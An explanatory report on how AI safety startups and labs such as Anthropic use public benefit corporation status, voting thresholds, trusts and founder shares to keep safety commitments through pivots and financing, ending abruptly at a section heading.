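# Keeping an AI safety company to its mission when its business changes

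## How a change of business can undo a safety commitment

An AI safety company is a business founded to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence could do. Some sell pre-release tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. Others sell tools for inspecting a model's inner workings, or software that monitors a model in use. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are far larger and build the most capable systems themselves, but both started with a stated concern for safety and are the best-documented cases.

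A safety commitment is a promise to do or not do something in order to reduce harm from AI. Founders of AI safety companies tend to make such promises early, and may put them in the company's legal papers, a contract or a policy on its website. If the company later finds other customers, takes on investors or accepts an offer from a larger firm, the promise can lose its force without anyone having decided to drop it. A lock is any arrangement that makes a commitment harder for later decision-makers to drop. Locks range from a sentence in a founding document to a trust that chooses the directors, and they differ a good deal in which commitments they protect and the burdens they impose.

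### What counts as a pivot

Startup founders call a change of direction a pivot, and *To Pivot or Not To Pivot*, a study of startups' revenue, treats it as standard practice among new ventures. The term comes from the American entrepreneur Eric Ries, who set it out in *Pivot, don't jump to a new vision* (2009), a post on his blog, Startup Lessons Learned. He argued that successful startups change direction but keep what they have learned about their customers. A company might sell much the same product to different customers, solve a different problem for the same customers, or rebuild itself around a single feature. PayPal's users ignored its elaborate cryptography for handheld devices and flocked to its email payments, so PayPal became a payments company.

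In a 2011 Xconomy interview, *Eric Ries and the Origins of the Lean Startup Theory*, Ries compared a startup that pivots to a traveler bound for New York who finds the road closed and takes a boat. The strategy changes, but the goal stays the same. His 2009 post, however, allowed that repeated pivots may take a company far from its original vision. This difference matters little to most businesses, but it matters to a safety company because its promise was about the goal. Neither account includes a step for checking that the company is still pursuing that goal.

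Ries, who popularized the method, now seems to agree that something was missing. In *I wrote the playbook that built Big Tech* (2026), he admitted that he had taught founders how to build something worth protecting but not how to protect it. His evidence is anecdotal and includes an unnamed professor whose drug-designing AI could also design poisons, and who feared that investors would replace him with someone less careful.

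Ries had mostly products and customers in mind when he wrote about pivots. A change of legal form or owner can also undo a safety commitment, so "pivot" here means any change in what a company sells, to whom, in what legal form or under whose ownership. This report separates four kinds because they need consent from different people and affect promises differently.

The most ordinary change of business is a new product or customer. For example, a company that tests AI models for hospitals might start testing them for armies. Managers can often make such a change on their own authority, and a promise written with hospitals in mind may not cover armies.

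When a company moves from research to sales, it starts to judge its success by revenue instead of findings. A research group can easily keep a promise to publish everything, but once it has paying customers, keeping that promise helps competitors and may embarrass those customers.

A move from nonprofit to for-profit changes whom the directors answer to. A nonprofit corporation has no stockholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, recounts how OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations, then created for-profit subsidiaries because it needed more capital than donors gave. Investors in these subsidiaries had their profits capped at up to one hundred times their investment. OpenAI later announced that the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company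 whose directors must balance stockholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. Plans can also shift from for-profit to nonprofit. In *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, a forum post, someone building Coordinal Research, a group that works on automating safety research, described leaning toward becoming a nonprofit after first planning a startup.

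When a company is sold to another, its staff, code and product go to an owner who made none of the original promises. A contract with an outsider may still bind the buyer, depending on its terms and how the sale is structured, but the buyer can drop a policy that was only on the seller's website.

### Who decides in a US startup

Most startups that raise venture capital in the United States incorporate in Delaware, whatever state they work in, so Delaware law sets the usual rules. Founders create a company by filing a certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. The stockholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the officers, such as the chief executive, who run the business day to day.

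Stockholders have less control over a company than a newcomer might expect. Open Casebook explains that they have no right to manage the business; that authority belongs to the board. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, the board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the executives, and only some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent. Under the "business judgment rule", courts will not second-guess a board's decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors have no conflicting interest and they act carefully and in good faith. Switching to a product that earns more is a clear example of a business judgment.

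The stockholders' main power is to replace directors. Under Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director without cause. But if the certificate of incorporation gives one class of stock the right to elect a particular director, only that class can remove that director without cause. If directors serve staggered terms, stockholders usually need cause to remove them.

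The certificate is harder to change than anything else the company writes for itself, but it commonly contains nothing that would stop a pivot. The Delaware Code lets founders state the company's purpose as "any lawful act or activity", and most do. According to Open Casebook, the board must propose any amendment to the certificate, and holders of a majority of all outstanding shares must then approve it. Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, some changes also need a separate vote by the class of stock they affect.

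| What might change | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| An ordinary policy, including a published safety policy | The officers or the board, at any time |
| The product or the customers | The officers, with the board for anything large |
| The chief executive | The board |
| The directors | The stockholders, or the class of stock that elects the seat |
| The certificate of incorporation | The board and a majority of outstanding shares, sometimes with a class vote as well |
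| A contract with an outsider | The company and the other party together |

Most safety commitments start in the top row. But under Section 141, the board manages the company "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the certificate, so founders can write exceptions into the certificate while they still hold the votes. They can give a class of shares the right to choose directors, or give some directors more votes than others. Several kinds of lock depend on that permission.

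### What investors buy, and why they need an exit

Founders don't hold a majority of the votes for long. A startup that spends more than it earns sells new shares to cover the gap, and each sale shrinks the earlier owners' percentage, which is called dilution. If the founders start with the whole company and each round of financing sells new shares that make up 20 percent of the enlarged total, they own 80 percent after one round, 64 after two, 51 after three and 41 after four. Founders lose their majority sooner if the company also sets aside shares for employees.

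The new investors usually buy preferred stock, which carries rights that the founders' and employees' common stock lacks. Preferred holders typically get their money back first if the company is sold for a disappointing price, and they often elect a director of their own. They also get protective provisions, which bar the company from certain acts without their consent, commonly including selling the company, changing the certificate and issuing shares that rank above theirs. Some financing agreements also require the consent of an investor's director before the company enters a new line of business. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code allows a corporation to make contracts with current or prospective stockholders, despite the board's general authority. Investors may well hold a veto over a pivot, but they negotiated it to protect their money and have little reason to use it against a profitable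 pivot.

A venture fund raises money from backers such as pension funds and university endowments, and has to return cash to them at the end of a fixed period, commonly about ten years. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the cash comes mainly when another firm buys the company or when it lists on a stock exchange. Many of a fund's companies will return little or nothing, so the fund relies on a few that grow very large. A small, steady business that keeps its promises and is never sold can therefore be a poor result for the fund, even if it is a success for its founders. An investor who presses a safety startup toward a bigger market may simply be trying to repay the fund's backers.

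### How drift happens without bad faith

Mission drift is the gradual movement of a company's decisions away from its founding purpose. An invented example is a twelve-person startup that tests AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software. The startup builds simulated offices, runs an agent in them and records whether it does anything dangerous. On its website, the startup promises to publish the result of every safety test it runs. It has $3 million in the bank, spends $250,000 a month and earns $50,000 a month from testing contracts, so it will run out of money in fifteen months.

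In *Why Startups are Agile and Opportunistic* (2010), the entrepreneur Steve Blank advises founders to treat stalled revenue as a fault in the business model rather than in the sales staff, and to change the model. Allen, Combs and colleagues found two types of pivot in interviews and other qualitative work with entrepreneurs. Companies that had spotted a better opportunity changed slowly and in part, while companies under threat from within changed quickly and thoroughly. If the same is true of safety startups, they have the least time to think about an old promise when their business changes most. Large companies are under pressure too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that many leading AI developers run at enormous losses despite their revenue, and that their owners and managers probably feel pressure to survive as well as to compete for the market.

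Next, a better-paying use of the same skill turns up. A large AI developer offers $200,000 a month, exactly enough to close the gap, to rent the simulated offices for training its agents rather than testing them. The engineering is almost identical and the money would keep the testing team employed, so it is hard to blame the founders for saying yes. Yet the post from Coordinal Research raised training environments of this sort as a possible example of a product that does harm whatever the seller intends. A commenter there suggested that safety-minded founders keep ending up near such products because their commercial edge comes from expecting very powerful AI sooner than the market does. This is opinion from a forum thread, and others in the thread praised particular safety-testing firms, but finding a dangerous ability does often take similar skills to producing one.

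The new contract has deadlines, so the company hires its next eight employees to build training environments. They have never known the company to do anything else. The developer now supplies 80 percent of the company's income. *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises*, a conceptual paper on businesses with social aims, names high dependence on one provider of resources as a cause of drift, and few founders in this position would argue with their main customer. The Harvard Law Review chapter uses the term "superstakeholders" for parties that have this kind of hold over a company and also a stake in its future profits.

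Finally, the testing contracts lapse and nobody renews them. The promise is still on the website. It no longer describes anything the company does.

No one proposed abandoning safety, and pivots seem to normally happen this way. In *What is a pivot?*, Kirtley and O'Mahony (2023) followed seven young energy and clean-technology firms through 93 strategic decisions. No firm pivoted through a single decision. Each added or dropped one element of its strategy at a time, and the changes added up to a new direction. The sample was small and from another industry, and the study examined strategy, not missions. Still, it suggests a weakness in any mission lock that requires a vote on a change of direction, because the company may change direction without ever holding that vote.

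Something similar has happened in microfinance, the business of making small loans to poor people. *Anchors Aweigh*, by Grimes, Williams and Zhao, cites research on lenders that kept making loans but drifted by making larger ones, which moved them toward wealthier clients. The paper instead defines mission drift as a gap that outsiders perceive between an organization's actions and its image. By that definition, a company could cure drift by changing its image, and the paper describes Facebook adopting a new mission statement amid criticism of its handling of users' data. Defining drift by what a company does is more useful for AI safety, since a dangerous product is equally dangerous whether or not anyone has noticed a gap.

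Their other argument, that drift can benefit an organization that needs to respond to a changed world, is harder to dismiss. A founder who learns that her tests do nothing to reduce harm ought to stop selling them, and a lock that prevented her from stopping would preserve the mission's wording but defeat its purpose. Hart and Zingales, the economists who coined the term "amoral drift", were worried about companies dropping social commitments under market pressure, which is a narrower concern than change in general.

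### Broken promises, irrelevant promises, and four questions for any lock

The invented startup kept its promise to the letter, but the promise had become irrelevant. The startup no longer ran safety tests, so it had no results to publish. If it had kept testing, caught its largest customer's agent stealing passwords, and withheld the result, it would have broken the promise. Someone would have made that choice on a particular day, and a journalist or a judge could have compared it with the promise's text.

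A broken promise needs someone with the power and the will to enforce it, but more enforcement doesn't help when a change of business has made the promise irrelevant. If the founders had put their publication promise in the certificate of incorporation and required a two-thirds vote to change it, the promise would have survived without affecting what the company did. They would have needed either to word it to cover later businesses too, or to require the company to revisit it whenever its business changed.

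Four questions bring out how well a given lock copes with either failure.

A precise safety commitment is easier to enforce than a broad one, but more likely to stop applying when the company's business changes. "We will publish every test" covers only testing and lapses if the company stops testing. "We will develop AI responsibly" applies to whatever the company does next, but reasonable people could disagree about whether the company has breached it, and a court would probably defer to the directors. No drafting removes this trade-off altogether, though a promise about a kind of harm ("we will not sell systems that train agents to attack computer networks") can keep applying through more changes of business than one about a product.

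The table above shows who can formally change the commitment. In practice, this depends on who will hold those positions after three rounds of financing. A clause that needs a majority of shares to amend gives strong protection while the founders own 80 percent, but weaker protection once they own 41 percent, because the other shareholders could then outvote them.

A safety commitment can be enforced only if someone has standing (the legal right to bring a particular claim to court) and a reason to use it. In an ordinary corporation, the people who can sue the directors over their duties are mostly stockholders, who may profit from the breach. Members of the public who would be harmed by a dangerous product generally have no legal claim to enforce the company's internal promises.

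A company that breaks a safety commitment may have to pay damages, lose customers, or see people it cannot replace resign, and these losses have to be weighed against what it gains. The training contract in the example is worth $2.4 million a year, so a $100,000 penalty would equal about two weeks of the contract's revenue, and a sensible manager would treat it as a fee. A much larger penalty deters a healthy company, but it has less effect on one with two months of cash left, which faces closure whether it keeps the commitment or breaks it.

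## The case for writing the mission into the company's legal purpose

Founders can change what their directors owe, and to whom, by forming the company as a public benefit corporation (PBC). This takes a few extra lines in the certificate of incorporation. These duties apply from the start, whereas a penalty works only on people who are already tempted to break a promise. Anthropic and OpenAI are both PBCs, as are a few much smaller listed companies such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker.

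The best argument for writing the mission into the company's legal purpose is that it helps directors who already want to put safety ahead of money but worry that stockholders will sue them for it.

### Freedom to turn down a high offer

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrated that worry with the sale of Twitter in an Associated Press story that Boston 25 News carried in November 2026. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to police a public square, he said, refusing him would have breached their duties because Musk had offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors might have had to consider more than the price. (The story dates the takeover to 2021, but Musk made his offer in April 2022 and completed the purchase that October.)

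The rule closest to this example is called Revlon, after a 1986 case about the cosmetics company. When directors sell control of an ordinary company, they must get the best price reasonably available, as the law firm Sidley explains in *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026). They may consider employees, customers or the public only where stockholders also gain.

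Gadinis's version is slightly too strong, because an ordinary board that has not decided to sell has more freedom to refuse a bid. In 2011 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes about Delaware companies, let the directors of the gas supplier Airgas keep blocking a bid that they sincerely thought was too low. But they had to justify their refusal by what they thought the shares were worth. A board that thought the price was excellent but the buyer was dangerous would have had a much weaker defense, and the PBC form helps most in that situation.

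Writing the mission into the company's legal purpose helps less with a change of product, since the business judgment rule already covers most such choices. If the hypothetical startup were an ordinary corporation, its directors could have refused the $200,000-a-month training contract on the ground that it would hurt the company's reputation with its testing customers. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could also have refused because the work might be dangerous, and recorded that as their reason. This gain is modest but real, because directors who must present a safety decision as a commercial one will struggle when the commercial argument is poor. It was poor here because the company was losing $200,000 a month, exactly what the contract would have paid.

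### What a Delaware PBC must do

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, sections 361 to 368, requires the certificate of incorporation of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to identify one or more specific public benefits in its statement of purpose and to state in its heading that the company is a PBC. A public benefit can be a positive effect on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders, or a reduction of negative effects, which suits a safety company well. Share certificates and notices of stockholder meetings must also disclose the company's status, so an investor can't easily claim to have bought in without knowing it.

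Section 365 does not rank the interests that directors must balance. It also protects directors through a safe harbor, under which a balancing decision satisfies their duties to the company and its stockholders if they were informed, had no conflicting interest, and did not make the rare kind of decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Founders can make the duty to balance stricter. By default, a director who has no conflict of interest but fails to balance has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. Section 365 lets the certificate change this default, so founders could make a failure to balance count as disloyalty. That would expose directors to personal liability, because a Delaware certificate can excuse them from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. Good candidates might then refuse to serve, particularly at a startup that can't afford much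 insurance for them.

At least every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement of its progress on its public benefit. The statement covers the board's objectives, the standards it adopted to measure them, the facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board therefore chooses the standards as well as reporting the results, and it has to report only to stockholders. The certificate or bylaws (the company's internal rules) may also require the company to report every year, publish the statement, use an outside standard, or obtain outside certification.

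People often confuse B Corp certification with the public benefit corporation (PBC), which is a legal form. The nonprofit B Lab awards this private certification to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. A PBC does not need it, and letting it lapse does not change the directors' legal duties. For a small startup, applying is probably a poor use of the founders' time.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must own at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares, alone or together. Users of the product and members of the public have no claim, because section 365 rules out any duty to them based on the public benefit. Suppose the founders gave a charity 5 percent of the company at the start so it could act as a watchdog. If investors then bought 20 percent of the enlarged company in each financing round, the charity would hold 2.05 percent after four rounds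 and 1.64 percent after five. After the fifth round, it could sue only if joined by stockholders with at least another 0.36 percent.

The shareholding needed to sue falls steeply when a company lists on a stock exchange, because a shareholder then needs only 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic joined the Nasdaq in November 2026 at a value of more than $1 trillion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), so 2 percent would be at least $20 billion. Many of Anthropic's employees presumably hold $2 million in shares, although they may not want to sue the company that made them rich.

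### Broad and narrow purposes

The statute requires a "specific" benefit, but companies have used very general language. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked at Anthropic's certificates, which Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware. In the 2021 certificate, the benefit was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 had "for the long term benefit of humanity" instead. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quoted almost the same words in June, so that wording seems to have lasted.

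The change probably had little legal effect. "Long term" may help a director who wants to delay a profitable release, but it could equally help one who accepts a risk now for later benefits. Both versions also make developing advanced AI part of the benefit, so the clause would help a director who wanted to build such systems carefully more than one who concluded that Anthropic should stop building them.

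Musk's AI company, xAI, chose an even broader purpose when it formed as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of a PBC. According to The Decoder, its purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Almost any profitable business could claim to do this.

A narrow purpose for the invented startup might read: "The corporation will reduce serious harm from AI agents by testing them before release. It will not supply any product or service for training AI agents to attack computer networks or steal passwords." The second sentence names forbidden acts, so a court could decide whether the company had done them without judging how well the directors balanced competing interests.

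If the founders only add a public benefit to the usual "any lawful act or activity" clause, as the Delaware Code allows, the company can still enter any lawful business, and directors weigh the benefit alongside their other considerations. To rule out a business, the founders would need to write the prohibition as a limit on what the company may do. Section 124 of the code then allows a stockholder, even one who owns less than 2 percent of the shares, to ask a court to stop an act that exceeds the company's powers.

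Yet this clause would not have stopped the drift in the example. The customer wanted to train agents for ordinary office work rather than hacking, so the clause would have allowed the contract. A ban on supplying any training environment would have blocked it, but would also have stopped the startup from helping developers train agents to behave more safely, which might have been its most useful later business. The broad wording would have applied to the contract, but directors who wanted the money could easily have argued that it benefited humanity.

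The statute allows more than one stated benefit, so founders can combine a broad aim with a few prohibitions. The prohibitions are best limited to acts the founders would reject in any business they can imagine, because a longer list is likely to include something a future board has good reason to change.

### Who can take the purpose out again

A Delaware company can now reword its stated benefit or give up PBC status with a board proposal and the approval of a majority of the outstanding shares, as with most other changes to its certificate. The law used to require special votes, and the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had a section on the votes required for certain amendments and mergers. The current text has no such requirement, so older guides may describe a protection that no longer exists.

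The change also made the form easier to adopt. Open Casebook explains that an ordinary company can become a PBC by amending its certificate. The software company Veeva Systems did so in 2021, eight years after going public. Founders who want the form to be harder to abandon than to adopt must write a supermajority requirement (a voting threshold above one half) into the certificate. Under section 242 of the code, later stockholders can remove that clause only by the same larger vote. The clause should also cover mergers, because a merger can replace the whole certificate.

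Two thirds is a common choice. The table shows how long it would protect the purpose in the earlier dilution example, where new investors buy 20 percent of the enlarged company in each round.

| After round | Founders | Investors | Who can pass an amendment by simple majority | Who can pass it by two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 0% | Founders | Founders |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | Founders | Founders |
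| 2 | 64% | 36% | Founders | Neither side alone |
| 3 | 51.2% | 48.8% | Founders | Neither side alone |
| 4 | 41.0% | 59.0% | Investors | Neither side alone |
| 5 | 32.8% | 67.2% | Investors | Investors, if united |

The founders can amend the purpose alone until the second round. From the second round to the fourth, the founders and the investors can each block a change. After the fifth, the founders hold just under the third of the votes needed to block a change, so investors who vote together can pass one.

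Compared with a simple majority, the higher threshold delays the investors' power to change the purpose by only one round, and the founders lose their own power to amend it two rounds sooner. That makes it a poor choice if the main danger is a purpose that no longer fits the business, since the founders would need investors' votes to fix it from the second round on. It looks better if the founders trust their early backers, because the investors' margin after round five is only about half a percentage point. If nobody buys shares twice, the first-round investors still hold 8.2 percent at that point and could block the change by siding with the founders. A three-quarters threshold would prevent even united investors from changing the purpose on their own until the seventh round.

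These figures cover stockholder votes only. The board must normally propose the amendment, so investors with enough votes but no board support would first have to replace directors, which may not take long. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), Fan and Nguyen describe venture investors who take board seats as a condition of funding and often hold most of the votes as a group. The protective provisions that come with preferred stock also commonly let investors veto changes to the certificate from the first funding round on, whatever percentage the founders hold.

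The table leaves out any option pool (shares set aside for employees), and real dilution can be much worse than in the example. Fan and Nguyen cite a lawsuit involving the networking company NetScaler, where the venture firm Sequoia ended up with 60 percent and the founder with 3 percent.

A voting threshold also can't protect the purpose when the people who control the votes want it gone. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relayed a CNBC report, records filed with Nevada's secretary of state show that xAI gave up its benefit status in May 2024, after little more than a year. The accounts appear to rely on this one set of filings, but official records are good evidence of a change in legal form. xAI raised $6 billion the same month, though that may not be why it gave up the status.

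Few people seem to have noticed when xAI stopped being a benefit corporation. Its own lawyers reportedly still described it as one in a lawsuit a year later. A founder could easily make such a change harder to miss by requiring, in the certificate of incorporation, that the company publicly announce a proposed change before the vote.

### Permission without compulsion

Critics of the PBC form say that it permits directors to choose safety but seldom compels them to. Directors must balance several interests, but no rule sets how much each one counts. They also choose how to measure success, and the safe harbor protects almost any informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest. A board that approves a dangerous product after careful discussion is about as safe from a lawsuit as one that rejects it. In the Associated Press story, Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech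 Policy Institute, expected the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Legal experts told NPR that the demands of being a public company may cloud decisions that could hurt the share price, such as delaying a risky model.

Anthropic's preliminary prospectus, the document that describes the company to buyers of its shares, uses the capitalized term "Company Purpose" 42 times in 318 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). But the prospectus gives no assurance that Anthropic will achieve that purpose. Companies routinely hedge in a prospectus, so this is weak evidence of bad faith. Still, an investor who relied on the purpose would have little basis for complaint if Anthropic didn't achieve it.

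The first court decision on how far even the permission went came on July 29, 2026, when the Delaware Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.* (2026). The company involved, MPower Financing, was a PBC that financed international students, and in early 2025 it was running out of cash. Two of its lenders offered $20 million and proposed to convert its debts to them into shares. The deal would raise the lenders' holding from around 25 percent to nearly 85 percent, according to *Delaware Chancery* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net.

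A special committee of the board approved the deal, and current and former stockholders sued the committee for breach of duty. According to Cooley (2026), Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that he could not apply Revlon's price test to the directors because the PBC statute required them to balance other interests as well. He dismissed the case under the safe harbor. He also suggested that courts might apply a modified test, "PBC enhanced scrutiny", to sales of control, but Reed Smith notes that he did not settle what it would involve.

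The ruling strengthens the case for the form because a board that refuses the highest bidder on safety grounds no longer has to guess whether Revlon applies. The MPower directors also won before the parties exchanged evidence, which is usually the expensive part of a lawsuit. For a startup with a few months of cash, a cheap early dismissal may matter more than an eventual victory. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) adds that PBC directors "can and must" balance competing interests, so a board that looked only at price would be neglecting a duty, even if few people could sue over it.

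Many startup boards may not get the same protection, because the safe harbor covers only disinterested decisions. The plaintiffs accepted that MPower's committee was independent and disinterested, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). A typical venture-backed board includes founders who may be offered jobs by the buyer and investors whose funds need to return cash. Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict under section 365, but a personal interest in a particular deal could. The ruling also comes from a trial court, and the Delaware Supreme Court could disagree.

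PBC status may also make a company less attractive to investors. Axios wrote that it could cause some investors to discount Anthropic's stock, and Reuters reported in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* that the company's filing warned its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with financial interests. The listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR, so any discount did not keep buyers away. That is weak evidence about a twelve-person company seeking its first investors, who have less reason to accept unusual terms.

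On balance, the form is worth having for a safety startup whose directors mean to use it, since it takes little to adopt and removes a legal excuse for selling to the wrong buyer. But it won't make directors want to refuse such a sale. Votes can also change hands quickly when a company runs out of cash. MPower's lenders gained nearly 85 percent of the votes in one transaction instead of five rounds, which would be enough to pass an amendment under a two-thirds or three-quarters threshold.

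## The case for giving trustees or founders lasting control

MPower's lenders could take over because votes come with shares, and a company short of cash has little else to sell. A special share avoids this problem by carrying a defined power, such as the right to choose certain directors, that stays the same however much stock the company sells later. The share itself has little or no economic value. Founders who create one have to decide who should own it.

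The owner of such a share can respond to changes in the business that a written promise didn't anticipate. In the invented testing startup, the promise to publish every test became irrelevant once the company turned to training environments. Someone with the power to replace its directors could have asked whether the new business served the mission at all. The drawback is that this protection is less fixed than a written clause, because the owner can change their mind.

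The obvious candidates for lasting control are trustees, who have no money in the company, and founders. Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, uses both. A trust chooses a majority of the company's directors, with an important qualification, and the seven co-founders control most other stockholder votes. On the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who could say no when the company's commercial interests and its mission conflict.

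### Judges with nothing to gain

Anthropic made its argument for trustees in a 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Directors answer to stockholders and are often paid in stock, so they have strong incentives to put stockholders first. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain for better terms, but members of the public who never deal with the company can't, and Anthropic thought AI might impose unusually large costs on them. It therefore gave the power to choose directors to five people who neither gain nor lose from the share price, and called this "a different kind of stockholder".

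These five run the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which is a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for named people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust serves a purpose instead, so it has no such people to enforce it. Delaware law lets a trust agreement name who may enforce it, and Anthropic's names the company and groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. This account of the agreement comes from *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were the company's outside lawyers on the design, so it is informed but not independent.

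Investors could therefore sue trustees who overstepped. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, first suspected that this clause would let stockholders subvert the trust. He later reported, in a comment under *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, that an independent person had told him the clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. He had not verified this. Even if it is right, the public still couldn't sue trustees who did too little.

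The trustees are also less independent of the company than their lack of a stake suggests. Anthropic's board chose the first five. Trustees now choose their own successors, but Morley and colleagues note that they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Each serves a one-year term, so a trustee who causes trouble soon needs colleagues' votes to stay on. The trustees can request any information reasonably suited to their purpose, but the company can refuse if answering would breach customers' confidentiality or clearly take disproportionate effort. These exceptions look sensible, but trustees judging a disputed safety decision will mostly rely on facts the company gave them.

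### Founders whom the market can't outvote

Anthropic argued in its listing documents that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to an early copy quoted by Reuters. The seven founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since. They presumably know why the company exists and can tell how a new product differs from the original plan.

Ordinary shares would not have kept the founders in charge. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* (September 2026), they split the company almost evenly, which left each with a modest stake. The revised prospectus lists between 241 and 245 million ordinary shares for each founder, including some options and stock awards, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together, the seven hold roughly 10 percent of the company. Each has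 pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave about 2 percent between them. With a separate voting share, they can donate their stock without handing control to whoever buys it.

The arrangement would also help protect the company from a hostile buyer. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it could make an unwanted merger or an attempt to remove directors more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relayed a CNBC report. The company listed this as a risk to investors, but for the founders this protection is much of the reason for the arrangement.

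Still, the founders are not impartial. If the company were worth $1 trillion, each founder's stake would be worth about $14 billion, including nearly $3 billion for the fifth that each plans to keep. They may well put safety first anyway, but outsiders have to trust that they will.

A worse problem is that founder control protects whatever the founders want. Reuters pointed to Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. For years, shareholders who wanted more caution had tried to raise such issues at annual meetings, but the company resisted them and they could never outvote its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. Similarly, xAI gave up its benefit status under the same founder who had chosen it.

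Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's figures on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Over three years, companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Investors evidently needn't fear founder control in itself. But founder control may not have caused the difference, because the most sought-after companies are best placed to insist on it. Share prices also don't show whether a company kept to its mission.

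Trustees seem better placed than founders to protect the mission when a company is being sold, since that is when founders stand to gain most. Founders seem better able to protect it during a gradual change of product, which outsiders may not notice until it is complete.

### How the trustees got their seats

Anthropic included an early version of the trust, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", in the documents for its first investors in 2021. The committee was not due to elect any directors until 2023, and the company spent the time until then looking for flaws in the design. In 2023 it created a special class of stock, Class T, for the trust alone. Other stockholders could not remove the trustees' chosen directors without cause.

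The trustees' power grew in stages. Class T was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The last stage would begin on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board found that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The fundraising condition was met first, and the trustees became entitled to a majority in November 2024. Anthropic explained the delay by saying that a young company works better with fewer people to consult and that an experimental design might need correcting.

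Class T also entitles the trustees to advance notice of some major actions. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported that the 2024 certificate gave them five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), adds that the company must notify them before it transfers a sufficiently capable model. Neither notice requirement gives the trustees a veto. Five days is enough time to call the directors they have already chosen, but probably not to find new ones.

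Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust. The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders or, until the trustees gained the right to elect most of the board, with the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also override the trustees and change the trust without them, which Anthropic called a "failsafe". Anthropic did not say how large the supermajority had to be, but AI Lab Watch found figures in the 2024 certificate, which offered two ways to reach the required vote.

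| Way to reach the vote | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups, each voting separately | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the first investors' preferred stock (Series A), and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of Series A, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
| All voting stock together, leaving out Class T | 75% | 85% |

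The change also needed approval from three quarters of the board, which meant four of the five directors. Once the trustees had elected three directors, at least two of those three would have had to agree. Stein-Perlman was wary of the thresholds at first but later called them "super reasonable", though he couldn't work out who held which shares.

However, these figures may not describe the failsafe. According to loops, the September 2026 certificate had no clause that let other stockholders override the trust, and they could convert Class T into ordinary stock only with the trustees' consent. The Delaware Code also limits an override, because an amendment that harms one class of stock generally needs that class's own vote, and the trustees hold all of Class T. Any way to override the trustees is therefore probably in the Trust Agreement, the contract that governs the trust.

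As of October 7, 2026, Anthropic had not published that agreement. The Voting Agreement, which may affect how the trustees use their share, and the Investors' Rights Agreement were also private. Companies that list in the United States must file many of their governing documents, and loops thought the first two agreements might become public that way. It is not clear that they have. The Associated Press, for example, based its account of the trust's powers on the prospectus, which is a summary.

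Anthropic could have published the Trust Agreement at any time. Meta funds a trust for its Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts, and anyone can read that trust's agreement. A deed of amendment from the Oversight Board (2023) lists the clauses that changed and attaches the complete new text. Outsiders have no good reason to give a company credit for a secret agreement, even if it is sound.

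### Five classes of stock

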